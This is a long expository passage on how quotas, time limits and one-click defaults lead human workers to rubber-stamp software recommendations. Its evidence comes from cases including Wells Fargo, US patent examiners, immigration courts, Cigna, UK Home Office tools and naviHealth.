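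Most of the improvement probably came from the loan officers judging applications better, not just from greater caution. The penalty did give them a reason to be cautious. Under basic pay it makes sense to approve any application with a better than even chance of repayment, but the penalty raises that threshold to two in three. Caution alone, however, would have led them to reject many good loans too, and the overall approval rate fell by less than 4 percentage points. The better judgement supports the view that people skip checks to save effort, since an attention problem should not have gone away when the pay changed. The support is only indirect, because these officers had no software suggesting answers to them.

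The volume scheme raised approvals by about 8 percentage points, from 71 percent under basic pay, and led officers to give the same files better risk ratings. Cole and colleagues found no clear drop in how much officers read, but their estimates don't rule out a moderate drop, and officers from private banks, considered separately, did read much less. On average, volume pay seems to have changed how officers used the information more than how much of it they looked at.

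Under this scheme, the officers turned down about a fifth of the applications, giving up 20 rupees each time, although they could have earned the most by approving every file without opening any. Cole and colleagues attribute this to the officers' concern for their careers and reputations. The officers knew that researchers were watching them, and they had an hour to judge six files, so they may have read more than they would have on a busy day at the bank.

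The penalty scheme also lost much of its effect when Cole and colleagues delayed payment by three months. Officers paid immediately bought about 1.2 more sections per file than under basic pay, but the increase disappeared with the delay. A benefits office that paid Joan for correct decisions would have the same problem, because it would have to wait for appeals before paying her.

### Invented accounts and unwanted accounts at Wells Fargo

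The bank Wells Fargo became notorious in 2016 because its staff had opened accounts without customers' permission. The *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which the bank's independent directors produced with an outside law firm, mainly blames sales goals and managers' pressure to meet them. Managers could track each employee's sales on a scorecard updated daily, and some phoned branches several times a day to ask about progress.

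The bonuses were fairly small. In early 2012 a branch banker who averaged about nine qualifying sales a day could earn $250 for the quarter, and one who averaged thirteen could earn $800. Employees who broke the rules blamed sales pressure more often than the pay scheme. Many believed they could lose their jobs for missing their goals, and some did. A quota can evidently have a strong effect even when little money depends on it, which matters for offices like Joan's, where the target affects a rating rather than a bonus.

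Some staff opened accounts that nobody had authorised. Others moved a customer's money into a new account so that the customer appeared to be using it. Consultants later identified about 1.5 million accounts, opened between 2011 and 2015, where this may have happened. The bank dismissed roughly 5,300 people for breaking its sales rules. This fabrication is poor evidence about checking, because inventing an account takes extra work to deceive the employer, whereas Joan does less work when she accepts a recommendation unread and may sincerely believe that it is right.

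Staff also sold accounts to customers who agreed to them but did not need them. This is closer to a skipped check, because the banker could have asked what the customer would use the account for. The comparison is still loose, since some managers told staff to sell products regardless of need.

The bank tracked this problem through the share of new accounts that received more than a token deposit. The share fell from about 90 percent in 2005 to below 80 percent in 2012, as the sales goals became harder to meet. It passed 95 percent by 2016, after the bank had slowed the growth of the goals and begun to watch sales practices more closely. The timing suggests that the goals caused the problem, but the bank changed several things at once. Staff who faked deposits would also have inflated the figures.

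Wells Fargo managers had set a minimum for the share of accounts that were funded, and at least one of them came to treat it as a target. The head of the Arizona region told a district manager that having every account funded carried "opportunity costs", and that branches should aim to stay above the minimum of 87.5 percent. A benefits office that required 95 percent accuracy could reason the same way and tell a caseworker who got 99 percent right that she was working too slowly. In September 2016, Wells Fargo announced that it would abolish product sales goals in its branches.

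### A quota for using AI

Some employers now set targets for how much their staff use AI. Workers can meet these targets by sending the software pointless requests. People in the technology industry call this "tokenmaxxing", after the tokens, or fragments of text, in which AI companies measure usage. For *When Less Is More*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) had access to what staff at one company had typed.

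In March 2025 a company that makes medical devices in China gave about 5,000 office, sales and technical staff an AI assistant that could search its product documents and customer records. Fewer than 15 percent tried it in the first month, so the company ordered everybody to send at least 200 queries a month. Staff who missed the target got a warning the first time, and those who missed it repeatedly faced a fine of about 2 percent of average monthly pay. The order introduced many people to the assistant, but only 59 percent had used it at least once by the end of June.

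Those who did use it mostly stopped when they reached the target. Gong and colleagues found that in the months when an employee sent at least one query, the employee sent exactly 200 in 12 percent of cases and no more than 220 in 95 percent. Usage also rose sharply at the end of the month. Each of the last few working days accounted for 7 or 8 percent of the month's queries, compared with about 3 percent for each working day in the first half. People who asked questions only when their work required it would have had no reason to follow this pattern.

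Gong and colleagues classed 31 percent of the queries as low quality. These were either exact repeats of a query the same person had already made that month, or queries that a language model classified as personal or unrelated to work. The model's classifications closely matched those of human reviewers on a sample of 1,000. The repeats were concentrated near the monthly deadline, which suggests that most were made to fill the quota rather than to get a better answer.

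In July, after branches complained that meeting the target took too much time, headquarters lowered it to 100. It announced the change in an ambiguous memo, which some branches treated as an order and others as a suggestion. Nineteen of the 42 branches in the study switched at once, eight switched later in the year, and 15 kept the old target until at least December. Because the branches switched at different times, Gong and colleagues could compare staff who worked under different targets in the same month.

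Suppose that monthly queries per person fall from 90 to 50 in a branch that switches, and from 90 to 80 in branches that have not switched. Something other than the new target, such as a holiday, must have caused the drop of 10 in the second group. It probably affected the first branch too, so the researchers would attribute only 30 of that branch's drop of 40 to the lower target. A branch that switches in September can serve as a comparison in July and August. The method assumes that usage in all the branches would have moved in parallel if none had switched. This could be wrong because branches made their own choices, but Gong and colleagues found no sign that usage in the groups had been diverging beforehand.

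They estimate that halving the target reduced usage by about 29 queries per person per month, or 30 percent. About 26 of those 29 were low-quality queries. The drop in useful queries was less than three, which could easily be due to chance. Some employees still stopped once they met the target. In 11 percent of active months under the new target, the employee sent exactly 100 queries.

Gong and colleagues could see what staff asked the assistant, but not whether they read, verified or used its answers. A person who sends the same question twenty times to reach a quota probably ignores most of the answers, and errors in unused answers do no harm. The risk lies in genuine queries, where a salesperson might copy a wrong product specification into an offer to a hospital. The study shows that people will fill a quota with worthless activity, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict, but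 not whether a usage quota makes them more careless with the answers they need.

Sales rose by 7 percent under the lower target. Gong and colleagues had sales figures for only about 500 people in eight branches, although the result held when they left out any one branch. They can't say why sales rose. The salespeople may have asked the assistant better questions, or they may have had more time for customers at the end of the month, when they would otherwise have been making up queries.

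## Case quotas and the time allowed for each decision

If Joan's office raises her target from twenty claims a day to thirty, she has 16 minutes for each instead of 24. How she will respond is harder to predict. She might read less of each file, but she might also read faster, work through lunch or give up time she had been wasting.

To learn how time limits affect decisions, researchers need to observe the same workers deciding similar cases with different amounts of time. Conditions at the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) are close to this, because the office gives examiners a set number of hours for each application and usually reduces those hours when it promotes them.

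### Time limits for patent examiners

A patent lets an inventor stop other people from using an invention for a number of years. Before granting one, examiners have to decide whether the invention is new and whether it would have been obvious to others in the field. They search the "prior art", meaning earlier patents and publications that describe the same or similar inventions. On average they spend about nineteen hours on an application, including the search, the written decision and replies to the applicant's arguments.

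US law presumes that an application deserves a patent, so the examiner must grant one unless she can give a reason to refuse. If she runs out of time before finding the earlier patent that would justify a refusal, she has to approve the application. The examiners in the main study of these time limits had no software recommending a decision, but the presumption gave them a default answer, much as the recommendation on Joan's screen does.

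In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2014) matched 1.4 million applications that the patent office had finished with between 2002 and 2012 to the pay grade and length of service of about 9,000 examiners. An examiner at grade GS-14 gets roughly half as many hours for an application as one at GS-7. Senior examiners no doubt work faster, as the office expects, but they may not be twice as fast.

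The table shows the hours allotted for an application in artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields. It also shows, in percentage points, how much more often examiners granted patents at each grade than they had at GS-7. Both sets of grant-rate estimates adjust for the calendar year and for lasting differences between examiners, and those in the last column also adjust for years of service.

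| Grade | Hours allotted | Rise in grant rate since GS-7 | Rise after adjusting for years of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | 10.2 | 3.2 |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | 13.5 | 5.0 |
| GS-13, can sign some decisions alone | 25.3 | 16.1 | 7.7 |
| GS-14 | 23.4 | 19.0 | 10.8 |

Other accounts of this study give different figures for the rise in grants, probably because the paper contains several. Frakes and Wasserman put the rise at 9 to 19 percentage points, or 13 to 28 percent. The low figure comes from a smaller group of examiners who started the study period at GS-7 and reached at least GS-14 before it ended. The abstract of the version published in 2017 reports the same pattern but doesn't give its size.

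### Separating time from experience

A simple comparison of senior and junior examiners would not isolate the effect of time. Senior examiners have fewer hours per application, but they also have more experience, and those who stay long enough to become senior may always have been more inclined to grant patents. Lemley and Sampat found in 2012 that more experienced examiners granted more patents, but they had no data on promotions and couldn't tell which of these differences was responsible.

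Frakes and Wasserman compared each examiner with herself at an earlier grade, so an examiner who had always been generous could not distort the result. Examiners also have more experience after a promotion than before, but they are promoted at different speeds, which makes it possible to separate the two effects. Suppose Ann and Beth join the office on the same day, and Ann reaches GS-13 after three years and Beth after five. In their fourth year they are equally experienced, but Ann has fewer hours per application. If Ann's grant rate jumps after three years and Beth's only after five, something about promotion must be causing the jumps.

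Grant rates between promotions are further evidence against experience as the cause. They jumped when examiners reached GS-14, then drifted down, falling about 2 percentage points by the fifth or sixth year in the grade and about 7 by the ninth. If experience made examiners more lenient, their grant rates should have kept rising. Higher pay is also an unlikely cause, because examiners get raises within a grade too. Newly promoted examiners were also unlikely to be getting better inventions, because supervisors assign applications more or less at random within each technical field.

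### Less searching and weaker patents

Promoted examiners also seem to have searched less. Each patent lists relevant prior art, supplied partly by the applicant and partly by the examiner. The examiner's share averaged about 55 percent, and it was 4 percentage points lower at GS-14 than at GS-7. Obviousness averaged 45 percent of the grounds for rejection, and its share fell by a similar amount. Rejecting an invention as obvious is especially slow because the examiner usually has to combine several earlier documents and explain why a skilled person would have put them together. These changes are small beside the rise in grants, and the examiner's share of the list is a crude measure of effort, but an examiner short of time would be likely to cut back on searching and combining documents.

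Frakes and Wasserman then used renewal rates to judge the quality of the extra patents. Owners have to pay fees to keep a patent in force, so renewing one suggests that they think it is worth the money. Owners were 21 percentage points less likely to renew patents that examiners had granted at GS-14 than those granted at GS-7 after four years, and 42 points less likely after eight. Frakes and Wasserman conclude that the extra patents were of below-average quality.

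That is probably right, but the extra patents can't explain the whole drop. Suppose an examiner grants 60 patents per 100 applications at GS-7 and 79 at GS-14. Even if owners renewed all of the original 60 and none of the additional 19, the renewal rate would fall by only 24 points. The estimated drop is 42 points, so either something else also contributed or the estimate is too high. The citation evidence is even less clear. Later patents cited those granted at GS-14 less often than those granted at GS-11, but about as often as those granted at GS-7. A patent may also have been legally valid even if nobody renewed or cited it.

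Lighter supervision could also account for part of the rise in grants. At the last two promotions in the table, examiners gain the right to sign some or all of their decisions without a superior's approval. Those two promotions account for 5.8 of the 10.8 points, by the estimates in the last column. Frakes and Wasserman reply that grants also rose at earlier promotions, when the formal rules on supervision stayed the same. They add that examiners who were merely slacking would have had no special reason to cut back on obviousness rejections. The second reply is weaker, because slackers might well avoid the most laborious work first.

 

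Frakes and Wasserman's study is strong evidence that patent examiners search less and grant more when they have less time per application, though the size of the effect is uncertain. Using their largest estimate of the effect, they calculate that the patent office would issue about 60,000 to 80,000 fewer patents a year if every examiner had as many hours per application as a GS-7 examiner. The office would also need far more examiners to get through the same number of applications.

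### Higher patent targets and AI search tools

The office still gives examiners fewer hours per application as their grade rises. The formula in USPTO's *The Role of a Patent Examiner in the IP Community* (2025) gives a GS-7 examiner about 39 hours for an application that a GS-12 would get 27 hours for and a GS-14 would get 20. In October 2025 the office also raised the share of their target that examiners must reach for a "fully successful" rating from 95 to 100 percent, which leaves the GS-14 about an hour less for the same application.

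Output now counts for 40 percent of an examiner's rating, up from 30. The weight on quality also rose by 10 points, while the weight on meeting deadlines fell from 30 percent to 10, so output and deadlines together now count for less. Supervisors must also do at least four in-depth reviews per examiner each quarter, up from two, and check every senior examiner's first decision on an application before it goes out. Examiners therefore have less time to search, but those who skimp on it are more likely to be caught.

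Some patent examiners expected quality to slip under higher production goals, according to Robertson's *As USPTO raises production goals, examiners' quality concerns grow* (2025). Examiners had complained of pressure before the goals rose. Nearly 50 took part in focus groups for *Patent Office Should Strengthen Its Efforts to Address Persistent Examination and Quality Challenges* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. They said they put the number of applications they reviewed ahead of the quality of the review.

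The office raised its targets to reduce a backlog of unexamined applications, which stood at about 838,000 in January 2025. GAO's *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office* (November 2026) reports that the office had cut the backlog to about 756,000 by August 2026, but that the average wait for a final decision had grown by 11 percent. The examiners' union and former officials told GAO that the heavier workload and reduced training could harm quality and drive examiners away. These are predictions, and the union has an interest in lighter targets, but they fit what Frakes and Wasserman found.

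The office has expanded its use of AI to search for prior art. In March 2026 its director, John Squires, told a House subcommittee that an AI search assistant delivers "a top ten list of prior art" before the examiner's first decision (Nixon Peabody, *USPTO extends AI-driven prior art pilot*, 2026). One pilot sends applicants a list of possible problems before the examination begins. The office hoped to include at least 3,200 applications (Zuhn, 2026), but by mid-April it had received only 169 petitions and granted 76 (IPWatchdog, *USPTO Pushes for More ASAP! Search Pilot Participants with Extended Deadline*, 2026).

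A list like this could relieve the pressure on examiners or make its effects worse. If it puts the most relevant patent at the top, an examiner with twenty hours may do a better search than she once did with thirty. If the relevant patent is missing, she may run out of time before looking beyond the list. Patent Progress' *GAO report confirms systemic patent quality issues at USPTO* (2025) quotes GAO's finding that the AI tools then available prolonged examinations. But in October 2026 the office's acting patents commissioner, Barry Schindler, said that giving examiners AI agents could shorten the review process to one year, according to *USPTO looks to AI agents to ease examiner workloads* (Graham, 2026).

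### A 700-case target for immigration judges

US immigration judges decide whether people facing deportation may stay in the country. They work for the Justice Department, which can set targets for them but not for ordinary federal judges. From October 2018, a judge had to complete at least 700 cases a year to get a satisfactory rating. The judge also had to have fewer than 15 percent of cases sent back by the appeals board and meet at least half of six deadlines, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DOJ announces it will evaluate immigration judges on how many cases they close*.

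A judge who works about 230 days a year must complete three cases a day to reach 700. Each case counts the same toward the target, but a contested asylum claim may need hours of testimony, while a judge can quickly order the deportation of somebody who misses a hearing. The target therefore gave judges a reason to order deportation when they might otherwise have set a new hearing date.

Judges ordered deportation for a missed hearing in 13.4 percent of hearings in the year before the target and 18.3 percent in the year after. Most of that rise probably had causes other than the target. Political scientists compared decisions by the same 335 judges in similar cases and estimated that the target raised the rate by about one percentage point, or roughly 5,000 additional orders in a year. Judges registered as Democrats changed their behaviour more than Republicans did. They may have been responding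 to what the administration wanted as well as to the target, or they may have been more willing before the target to give people a second chance to appear.

Even the smaller estimate is open to doubt. *Executive Control of Agency Adjudication*, another study of these courts, leaves out the quotas because its authors saw no credible way to measure their effect. The target took effect across the courts on the same date, so there was no comparison group of judges without it. There was such a group when the New England bank changed its loan officers' pay. The administration was also using other methods to influence the courts. The comparison of 335 judges covers only their decisions, so any change in how closely they read the files is inferred.

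The Justice Department dropped the target for individual judges in October 2021. In September 2025 the courts' acting director declined to bring it back "at the present time" and instead set targets for whole courts, such as completing within a year 95 percent of most cases involving people who are not in detention. The memo, *Case Priorities and Immigration Court Performance Measures* (Owen, 2025), argues that the old target was never demanding, since judges averaged about 958 completed cases in fiscal 2024 without it. That is a fair point about the number, but the average mixes quick orders with contested claims, so it doesn't show how much time judges spent on the contested ones.

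The courts have since become faster. They completed a record of nearly 974,000 cases in fiscal 2026, according to EOIR (2026), the agency that runs them. They held more than 1,300 "mega" hearings in June 2026, nearly three times as many as a year earlier, according to *Breakneck pace in immigration courts is driving up deportation orders* (Gonzalez and Mayes-Osterman, 2026). In these hearings, one judge may have dozens or hundreds of cases in a day. Many immigrants had little more than a month to prepare, down from about six months, and record numbers missed their hearings. The Justice Department replied that judges were still handling cases fairly and that delays hurt people with valid claims.

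Some of the harm from this speed would occur even if every judge were careful. If people miss hearings because they had too little notice, a judge who reads every file in full will still order more deportations.

### Auditors who sign for work they have not done

A finished decision seldom shows how much work went into it, and sometimes the record is misleading. Auditors check a company's accounts by working through a list of steps, such as comparing a sample of invoices with the ledger, and sign off each step when they complete it. Their firms set a time budget for the work, and staff who exceed it may get a worse evaluation. Accounting researchers call it "premature sign-off" when an auditor signs off a step without completing it or noting the omission.

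In surveys going back to the 1970s, many auditors have admitted to cutting corners, and they often blame tight time budgets. These surveys are weak evidence that the budgets are the cause, because auditors who cut corners have a motive to blame the budget. Other auditors finish the work in their own time and leave the extra hours off their timesheets. This protects the audit but makes an unrealistic budget look achievable the following year.

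Experiments don't depend on workers admitting to shortcuts. In an experiment the accounting researcher Linda McDaniel published in 1990, staff auditors did the same work under different amounts of time pressure. Those under more pressure worked more efficiently but less effectively. Premature sign-off is even easier for Joan, because the click that accepts a recommendation also records her as having reviewed the claim.

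### Time pressure with AI advice on the screen

None of these workers had a machine proposing the final answer. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) tested how time pressure affects people who do. They asked participants recruited online to choose medicines for sick aliens by applying logical rules to each alien's symptoms. An AI recommended the best medicine 60 percent of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20 percent of the time and a wrong one 20 percent of the time. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of inferior or wrong recommendations that participants adopted.

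The first experiment had 159 participants, who each worked four five-minute shifts. In two of the shifts, they saw a countdown for the whole shift and another that suggested spending no more than 60 seconds on each alien. Among people who saw the AI's advice from the start, overreliance was 51 percent without the timers and 56 percent with them, a difference plausibly due to chance. With the timers, they took 39 seconds per alien instead of 48, and their accuracy score fell only slightly, from 0.74 to 0.72.

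The study's design may have hidden an effect of the timers. Once people had worked with the timers, they kept up much the same pace without them, so the shifts without timers were not a clean comparison. This is also weak evidence that habits of hurrying can persist after the time pressure ends.

Swaroop and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which 316 participants each worked for twenty minutes, either with timers throughout or without them. This time the timers increased overreliance among people who saw the advice first (p = 0.008). If timers made no difference, a gap at least that large would turn up less than once in a hundred such experiments. Under time pressure, people who had to give their own answer before seeing the advice overrelied less than those who saw it first.

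Participants who took longer than 60 seconds saw the timer turn red but faced no penalty. The best performer in each group won $3, and the people without timers also knew that they should treat as many aliens as they could. The experiment therefore measured the effect of a visible clock on people who already had a reason to hurry. A quota backed by the threat of dismissal might well have a larger effect.

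*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), an experiment in pathology, found a similar shift. Its 28 participants assessed tissue samples with AI advice, sometimes under time pressure. With time pressure, their average reliance on the advice rose from 0.49 to 0.55, on a scale where higher numbers mean more reliance, while their confidence in their answers hardly changed. The rise doesn't show that they accepted more errors, because following good advice more closely would also have raised this measure.

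Swaroop and colleagues describe work by Cao and colleagues in which people answered first and then saw the AI's advice. Time pressure sometimes increased their reliance on the advice and sometimes reduced it, depending on the task and on when the pressure began. Someone who has already reached an answer may save time by ignoring the advice. Joan sees the recommendation first, so she has no answer of her own to use instead.

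The evidence differs for each link between a quota and an unchecked error. A higher quota necessarily leaves less time per case unless people work longer hours. The patent study is good evidence that less time causes less searching, and the second alien experiment shows that a clock can cause people to accept more bad advice. None of these studies varied a real quota for workers who had AI recommendations and could lose their jobs, so the claim that the whole sequence happens in an office like Joan's is an inference.

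### Claim denials at Cigna

The best-known example of people reviewing software's suggestions very quickly comes from the American health insurer Cigna. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported on a Cigna system called PxDx, which checks whether the diagnosis on a claim is one for which the company will pay for the procedure. If it isn't, the system puts the claim forward for refusal, and a company doctor signs the refusal, often as part of a batch. ProPublica reported that over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

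At that rate, doctors would have spent about 100 hours in total on all 300,000 refusals. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so the time alone is good evidence that the doctors weren't reading them. It is much weaker evidence of why. They may have been hurrying to get through their work, or following a procedure that didn't require them to open the file.

Cigna replied that PxDx is a simple sorting tool and does not use AI. It said the system speeds up payment for common, relatively inexpensive tests and treatments, and that because the review takes place after treatment, no patient is denied care. Matching codes may be a sensible way to handle cheap, routine claims, as it would be for Joan's bus fares. But a patient whose claim is denied can still end up with the bill, and may reasonably expect a doctor's signature to mean that a doctor has considered the case.

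Patients brought a proposed class action against Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and allowed others to proceed. The judge ruled on whether the complaint was legally sufficient and did not decide whether Cigna's reviews had broken the law.

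## When procedure makes one answer easier than the other

At Cigna, a doctor could refuse a whole batch of claims with one signature, but would have had to pick a claim out of the batch to approve it. Office software and rules often require more steps for one answer than for another, such as choosing from a menu, writing a paragraph or consulting a manager. A worker who is short of time has a reason to prefer the answer with fewer steps.

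Suppose Joan can accept a recommendation with one click but has to write a paragraph to reject it. After reading the file, she thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the recommendation is wrong. If being right is worth 10 points more to her than being wrong, rejecting is worth 6 points and accepting is worth 4. But if writing the paragraph takes 2.5 points of effort, rejecting is worth only 3.5, so she accepts a recommendation that she believes is probably wrong. Rejecting is worth the effort only if she is more than 62.5 percent sure that the recommendation is wrong.

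The paragraph also makes checking less worthwhile, because she has to write it whenever she finds an error. In the earlier arithmetic, it cuts the value of a check from 0.3 points to 0.2. If she had to write an equally long paragraph for either answer, the effort would cancel out, though she would get through fewer cases.

### The Home Office's immigration tool

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend people for enforcement action, such as preparing to remove them from the country. The tool applies fixed rules to the department's records and does not use machine learning. The campaign group Privacy International obtained the tool's training materials through freedom of information requests.

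Caseworkers can accept or reject each recommendation, and some versions of the tool also let them put it on hold. According to Privacy International's *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025), they must give a reason for rejecting a recommendation but not for accepting one. In the version for removals, they choose the reason from a drop-down menu and can add an explanation, so the extra work may amount to a couple of clicks. They must also update other Home Office systems so that the tool doesn't recommend the same person again, which probably takes longer. They have 20 days to change a rejection but five to change an acceptance. Privacy International counts this difference as another nudge towards accepting, though it seems more likely to leave a hasty acceptance in place than to affect the original choice.

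The Home Office asks for these reasons to find faults in the tool's rules and data, which is sensible. But it will learn only about the faults that caseworkers notice and are willing to report. An internal evaluation found that staff chose "not listed" as their reason disproportionately often. They may have been taking a shortcut, or the menu may have lacked the reasons they needed.

The same evaluation noted an "increased accepted rate" compared with the previous system. The rate could have risen because the tool encouraged rubber-stamping or because it picked out more suitable cases. Without an independently reassessed sample of recommendations, the Home Office could not tell which had happened.

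In its reply, recorded in the Information Commissioner's Office's *Decision notice* (2024), the Home Office said it had no targets for how many recommendations staff accept or reject, and that it encourages them to reject any that are inappropriate. It also said that accepting a recommendation doesn't carry out the action, because staff still have to enter it in the main casework systems. If so, accepting also involves extra work, and the difference in effort may be small. The commissioner accepted this account, but was ruling on whether the Home Office could withhold parts of its documents, not on how much care caseworkers took.

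Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* argues that "punishing targets and casework backlogs" leave officials little reason to look critically at a recommendation. The lack of a target for accepting recommendations doesn't refute this. Joan has no such target either, but her quota for decisions is enough to make the quicker answer attractive.

Privacy International's submission covers a second tool, which Home Office staff use in quarterly reviews of people who must wear GPS ankle tags while on immigration bail. The tool recommends either keeping the ankle tag or moving the person to a handheld tracker. It never recommends ending the tracking, and the review forms it generates have no ready-made text for that decision. The Home Office carried out 1,768 of these reviews between late May and mid-August 2023 and ended tracking in 0.9 percent of them, or about 16 cases.

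Quality checks on these reviews appear to add to the imbalance. If a caseworker keeps someone on an ankle tag, the checker sends back a report with any feedback, but if the caseworker moves the person to a handheld device, the checker can find the case unsuitable and return it to be changed. Only the more lenient decision can therefore create more work for the caseworker. The 0.9 percent figure is weaker evidence, because the Home Office may have had good grounds to keep tracking many of these people, and nobody has published how often staff would have ended the tracking if the form had made that easy.

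In August 2025 Privacy International complained to the Information Commissioner, arguing among other things that the human review was too superficial to satisfy data protection law. Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reported that the commissioner was investigating and that the group wanted the Home Office ordered to stop processing personal data with the two tools. Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* lists no ruling. *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, October 2026) still included IPIC among the systems the Home Office was trialling or using.

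### Profiling the unemployed in Poland

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups. A clerk interviewed each person at a computer, the software scored every piece of information from 0 to 8, and the total determined the person's group, which determined what help they could get, according to GISWatch. The questions sounded open, but the clerk had to choose from fixed answers. A question about the main obstacle to returning to work had 22 possible answers, according to HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society. About 2 percent of people ended up in the first group, 65 percent in the second and 33 percent in the third, where they had less chance of getting help.

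Officially, the result was advice and clerks could change it, but according to published figures they did so in fewer than one in a hundred cases. The result appeared after the clerk had finished the interview, so accepting the result took no further work.

Great faith in the software is unlikely to explain why clerks accepted its results. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reported that in the government's own evaluation, 44 percent of local job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work and 80 percent wanted the system changed. The evaluation surveyed offices rather than individual clerks, and a clerk can think a system pointless without believing that it has put a particular person in the wrong group. Even so, offices that admired the software would probably not have answered this way. Kuziemski and Misuraca's 2020 paper on the Polish system gave three reasons why clerks seldom questioned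 the results: lack of time, fear of repercussions from supervisors, and a belief that the process was objective.

The count of changes may also understate clerks' influence. A clerk who could see where an interview was heading might have changed the result by choosing a different answer from the menu, which would not have been recorded as an override.

Poland's human rights commissioner challenged the system on other grounds in the Constitutional Tribunal, which ruled in 2018 that parliament should have set out in law what data the software could use. The government then abandoned the system. Fundacja Panoptykon, a digital rights group, had studied statistics from 100 labour offices and interviewed officials and unemployed people. It had called for a right to appeal against the result, which would have given clerks more reason to look at the result before leaving it unchanged, at least if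 successful appeals had come back to them.

### A target for agreeing with the algorithm

The American company naviHealth, owned by the health insurer UnitedHealth, went further and made agreement with its software a target. It manages care for people in private Medicare plans, which mostly cover Americans over 65. Its algorithm, nH Predict, estimates how many days a patient will need in a nursing home after leaving hospital. The health news outlet STAT investigated the company in 2023. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's Denied by AI series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024), naviHealth told its case managers to keep patients' stays within 3 percent of the algorithm's prediction, and later within 1 percent. STAT's Online Journalism Awards entry, *Denied by AI*, adds that employees who did not comply could lose their jobs.

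A 1 percent target leaves case managers very little room for judgement. STAT reporters Ross and Herman describe a patient for whom the algorithm predicted a stay of 16.6 days. Three percent of that is about 12 hours, and 1 percent is about four. The company applied the target overall, so a case manager could presumably balance a long stay against a short one. But if she had 20 patients with that prediction, 1 percent of their combined stay would be only 3.3 days. A single patient who needed another week would put her over the target unless others went home early.

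Some employees argued that patients needed more time, but the company's medical reviewers deferred to the algorithm. A case manager who disagreed with the prediction therefore had to make an argument she would probably lose, and winning would have hurt her figures. Under these conditions, a high rate of agreement would be almost no evidence that the staff thought the predictions were right.

naviHealth told KFF Health News that it did not use the algorithm to make coverage decisions. UnitedHealth and naviHealth also told STAT that the algorithm was merely a guide. That may have been the formal policy, but staff could hardly treat a prediction as a guide if they might lose their jobs for departing from it by more than 1 percent.

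In a 2023 lawsuit against UnitedHealth, patients' families claim that patients who appeal denials based on nH Predict win more than 90 percent of the time, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. That figure can't be applied to all denials, because few patients appeal and those who do probably have stronger cases. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several of the claims but let the breach of contract claims proceed. The amended complaint focuses more on the lack of human oversight and less on the algorithm itself, according to the American Council on Science and Health's *The AIgorithm That Said No*. The same article cites a peer-reviewed study that found the algorithm reduced coverage of post-hospital care by 13 percent. Whether that harmed patients depends on how many of the lost days they needed.

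### Drug warnings that doctors dismiss

In hospitals, disagreeing with the computer is often quicker than agreeing with it. When a doctor prescribes a drug that may interact badly with another, a warning appears. She can dismiss it with a click or two, perhaps choosing a reason from a menu, but to follow it she may have to find another drug, change the dose or order blood tests.

Doctors override most of these warnings. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, counted 7,098 drug interaction warnings at a Saudi hospital in 2020. Doctors overrode 6,551 of them, or 92 percent. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) reports that override rates for medication alerts can exceed 90 percent, and warns that false alarms can make overriding a habit, so that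 clinicians miss important warnings.

Many of these dismissals are justified. A 2018 paper by Nanji and colleagues examined three years of medication alerts at a large American hospital, where clinicians had overridden 73 percent of the warnings about allergies, interactions and duplicate drugs. The researchers judged about 60 percent of the overrides appropriate. That share was 98 percent for duplicate-drug warnings but only 2 percent for advice to change a drug because of a patient's kidney function. A doctor who dismissed every alert by habit would therefore do little harm with the duplicate-drug warnings but would wrongly dismiss nearly all the kidney-related advice.

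A doctor may override a message and still follow its advice. In the Saudi hospital, the most common reasons doctors gave for overriding were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33 percent) and that they would adjust the dose as recommended (27 percent). If they did, about three-fifths of the overrides followed the advice. But doctors may also have chosen these reasons because they were the easiest way to dismiss the message, and Alanazi and colleagues' figures don't show whether the monitoring took place.

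Doctors don't dismiss every kind of warning so readily. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers 2,361 warnings about patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Doctors accepted 63 percent of the warnings overall, 96 percent for patients with no record of taking such painkillers and 40 percent for patients who had taken them. They seem to have considered whether the patient had already tolerated the drug, rather than clicking by reflex. Past tolerance may still be a poor guide to the risk from a new prescription, so we can't tell from these figures whether the dismissals were right.

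A heavy workload should lead people to choose the easier answer more often, producing more acceptances in Joan's office and more dismissals in the hospital. But direct evidence for the effect of workload on drug alerts is mixed. Emergency doctors, who are usually busy, accepted 72 of the 75 warnings they received about painkillers, although most of their patients may have had no history with these drugs. In a 2017 paper, Ancker and colleagues studied 112 primary-care clinicians and found that each additional reminder in a patient's visit made them about 30 percent less likely to accept one. They found no evidence that workload itself had an effect. The number of interruptions may matter more than the number of patients.

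If Joan's office let her reject the software's recommendation with one click and made accepting it harder, her override rate might rise towards the hospitals' without her reading any more pages. More claimants might then get money they weren't entitled to, or lose money they were entitled to, depending on what the software had recommended.

### Blame for following and blame for overriding

So far, Joan has faced the same consequences for accepting a bad recommendation as for overriding a good one. In many offices, the consequences would differ. If she accepts a bad recommendation, she can point out that her colleagues would have done the same, and her manager can blame the software's supplier. If she overrides a good one, the mistake is hers alone, and the record may contain her written reason for making it.

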